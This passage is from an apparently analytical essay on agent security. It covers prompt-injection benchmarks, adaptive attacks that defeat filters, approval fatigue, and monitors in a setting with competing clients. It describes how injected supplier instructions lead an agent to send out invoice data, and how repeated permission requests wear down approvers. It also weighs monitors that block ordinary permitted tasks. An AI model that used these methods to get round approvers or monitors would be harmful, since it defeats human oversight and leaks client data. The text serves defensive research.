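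But the attempts weren't independent, because they repeated 44 task designs 30 times each, with different models, instructions and random variation. If a defence stops a particular attack once, it will probably stop it again. With correlation *ρ* between runs of the same design, 1,320 runs are worth about

1,320 / (1 + 29*ρ*)

independent ones:

| Correlation between runs of one design | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
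|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,320 | 0.23% |
| 0.1 | 338 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 44 | 6.6% |

The results can't show which row is right, because every run had the same outcome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with the same problem. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's calls in place of the user. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in this mode. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.42% if all 720 attempts are independent, but 4.1% if each scenario counts as only one attempt.

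All these bounds assume that the tested attacks are a random sample of those the firm will face, but attackers don't choose at random. If the true success rate were 0.23% per attempt, an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each failure could do better.

A defence that stops every attack in a fixed test set can still fail against attacks that adapt to it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions. With the filter in place, the fixed attacks never succeeded, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks did without the filter. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

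An attack success rate of zero is also uninformative if the attacks would have failed anyway. Kravchenko and colleagues checked this on AgentThreatBench by encouraging agents to follow instructions embedded in data. Attacks then succeeded 40.0–69.2% of the time against agents with no rules or permissive rules.

If the labels and tool descriptions are right, a proof already shows that a monitor enforcing fixed rules will block the calls those rules forbid. The firm would therefore learn more from mislabelling a few files on purpose, adding a tool that sends data without declaring it, or restarting the agent halfway through a task than from repeating the same attacks.

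### Why AgentDojo can't test a week's work

AgentDojo appears throughout this literature because it made defences easy to compare, but it is a poor test of authority that an agent gradually loses over days. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their evaluation partly because current models resist its attacks without any defence, and partly because its tasks are short. An agent typically reads something, acts on it and finishes. If reading a web page removes the agent's permission to send email, that does no harm in a task with no emails left to send.

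AgentDojo also has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack. According to *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), the benchmark allows runs with several actions but doesn't require attacks that develop in stages.

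Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. AgentLAB spreads each attack over the inbox, calendar and files, so that no single tool result looks suspicious. *ROPE* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded against undefended agents 28.7–71.0% of the time, depending on which of three old models the agent used. ROPE's defence, which checks where each value came from, stopped every attack. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn as having longer tasks in which other people's instructions may be helpful. This makes it a harder test for a rule that treats all outside text as untrusted, because the agent sometimes needs to follow that text.

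Longer attacks still don't show whether an agent can do its job on Friday after everything it read from Monday to Thursday. A suitable test would contain:

- consequential actions spread over several simulated days, some of them after the agent has read confidential and untrusted material;
- two competing clients and at least one unrelated client;
- files whose labels the agent can't see until it is about to open them, with a known share of labels missing or wrong;
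- compaction, saved memories, sub-agents and at least one crash;
- pairs of identical requests that the rules allow after one history and forbid after another;
- careless leaks with no attacker, staged injections, and attackers who know the rules and can try again;
- people who approve requests in the middle of other work, with dangerous requests rare.

The results should include the share of required actions the agent completed each day. If that share falls from 95% on Monday to 60% on Friday with the rules on, but stays level with them off, the rules are removing permissions the agent needs.

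### How carefully people approve

An approval protects the firm only if the approver would refuse a bad request. Researchers often quote that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from John Hughes's March 2026 post for the company, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which doesn't give the sample size or the period it covers. In August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%.

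Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

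Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than employees would, because they weren't working on their own projects. Auto mode makes mistakes too, and in the March tests it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

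People's own accounts are only slightly more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

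The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. It then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Its members answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting rules. So the number of prompts is a poor measure of the burden on users. Yan's rules didn't depend on history, but the results suggest that the advisory firm shouldn't leave each employee to write the rules that separate clients.

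Attackers can exploit tired approvers by having the agent ask repeatedly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that this always worked against a simulated approver when nothing limited the number of requests. With limits, it still worked 45–60% of the time in most designs. The agents needed only 0.75 approvals per ordinary AgentDojo task, so a sudden run of requests should be a warning. Claude Code's auto mode stops and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

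### An approval screen that shows the history

Even a careful approver can't refuse a bad request if the screen leaves out what makes it bad. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but they don't show that the file's contents came from the full invoice rows.

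The researchers tested four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant made 12 decisions, and half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
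| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence that links the earlier events to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the participant read in the linking sentence that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. This wasn't labeled a violation, so the participant still had to compare it with the instruction to send only totals.

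Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, first the exact action and then the original instructions and the log. The benefit of the linking sentence is less certain. After adjustment, the sentence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

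Real approvers would probably do worse than the participants in this study, who had reason to be suspicious because half the requests were unsafe. With the plainest screen, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, refused 13.6%. The studies differ in other ways, but the rarity of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test probably explains part of the gap.

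Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor with small open models as agents, letting it block calls by itself. Blocking reduced runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 safe tasks. When the monitor lacked part of the event record and blocked whatever it couldn't judge, the share of safe tasks completed fell to 76.7%. People are therefore most useful for the cases the monitor can't decide. For the report to Alder, the screen should show that the agent has read the memo on fees and that Alder isn't among the memo's readers, with a link to the entry in the monitor's record.

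### Refusals that depend on something the user didn't see

On Monday, the partner asks the agent to email the airline a summary of fuel prices, and it does. On Tuesday, the partner makes the same request, but the monitor blocks it because the agent has since read Alder's files. The request, the recipient and the partner's permissions haven't changed, so the partner may well conclude that the system is broken.

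There seem to be no studies of whether users understand refusals of this kind. Parkinson and colleagues say that how to explain requests to an agent's owner is still an open question. There is reason to expect difficulty, because several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues felt they understood only what they could see an agent do. One said it was impossible to tell what sub-agents were doing.

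The closest experiment tested refusals to answer questions rather than refusals of permission. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI system's replies over 18 interactions. Explanations made people more satisfied with refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. People also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. If this carries over to permissions, explaining refusals won't make users more satisfied with a monitor that refuses often.

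A message for the partner might read: "This session has read Alder's files, so it can't email the airline. A new session can send the fuel summary." The partner can then see why the email was blocked and how to get the summary sent. The monitor should write the message from its own record, not from the agent's explanation. Someone who isn't allowed to know about Alder's plans needs a vaguer message, which will be more confusing.

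A warning like the one Capozucca and colleagues suggest, shown before the agent opens Alder's files, might work better than an explanation a day later. Researchers could test either approach by showing people a refusal, asking them which of several other requests would now succeed, and recording whether they start a new session, ask for an exception or paste the text into their own email.

### How much friction is worth accepting

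Friction can be worth accepting because a leak can't be undone, while a refused email usually delays the user by a few minutes. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often risky tasks come up. If 1% of 10,000 tasks are risky, then at the invented rates in the table, the rules would prevent about 32 forbidden outcomes and leave 990 more ordinary tasks unfinished, or about 30 for each outcome prevented. An advisory firm would accept that to protect a takeover price, but few firms would accept it to protect information that would do little harm if leaked.

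One argument against strict permissions is that people will switch off rules that get in their way. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Strict operating-system rules that users couldn't change also saw little use on ordinary computers, probably because they broke existing software and made more work for administrators.

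Switching off is costly even if only a minority do it. If a quarter of the invented firm's sessions ran on the static list, the rate of forbidden outcomes in risky tasks would be

0.75 × 2.5% + 0.25 × 35% ≈ 10.6%.

A looser set of rules that allowed 8% but that everybody left on would be safer.

This evidence is about prompts, however, and a rule can block a call outright without prompting the user. People who turn prompts off also haven't necessarily stopped paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some prompts can also be avoided. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompts by 84% by letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox.

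The advisory firm can act on both arguments by strictly enforcing only a few rules. Users should not control the wall between competing clients or the limits on who may receive their files, but a named person should be able to grant exceptions quickly. Rules that protect less can be looser or apply only after the agent has read something confidential. The firm should also track how many sessions run with any rule switched off and how often staff finish a refused task by hand in another program, because a monitor's own log will record neither.
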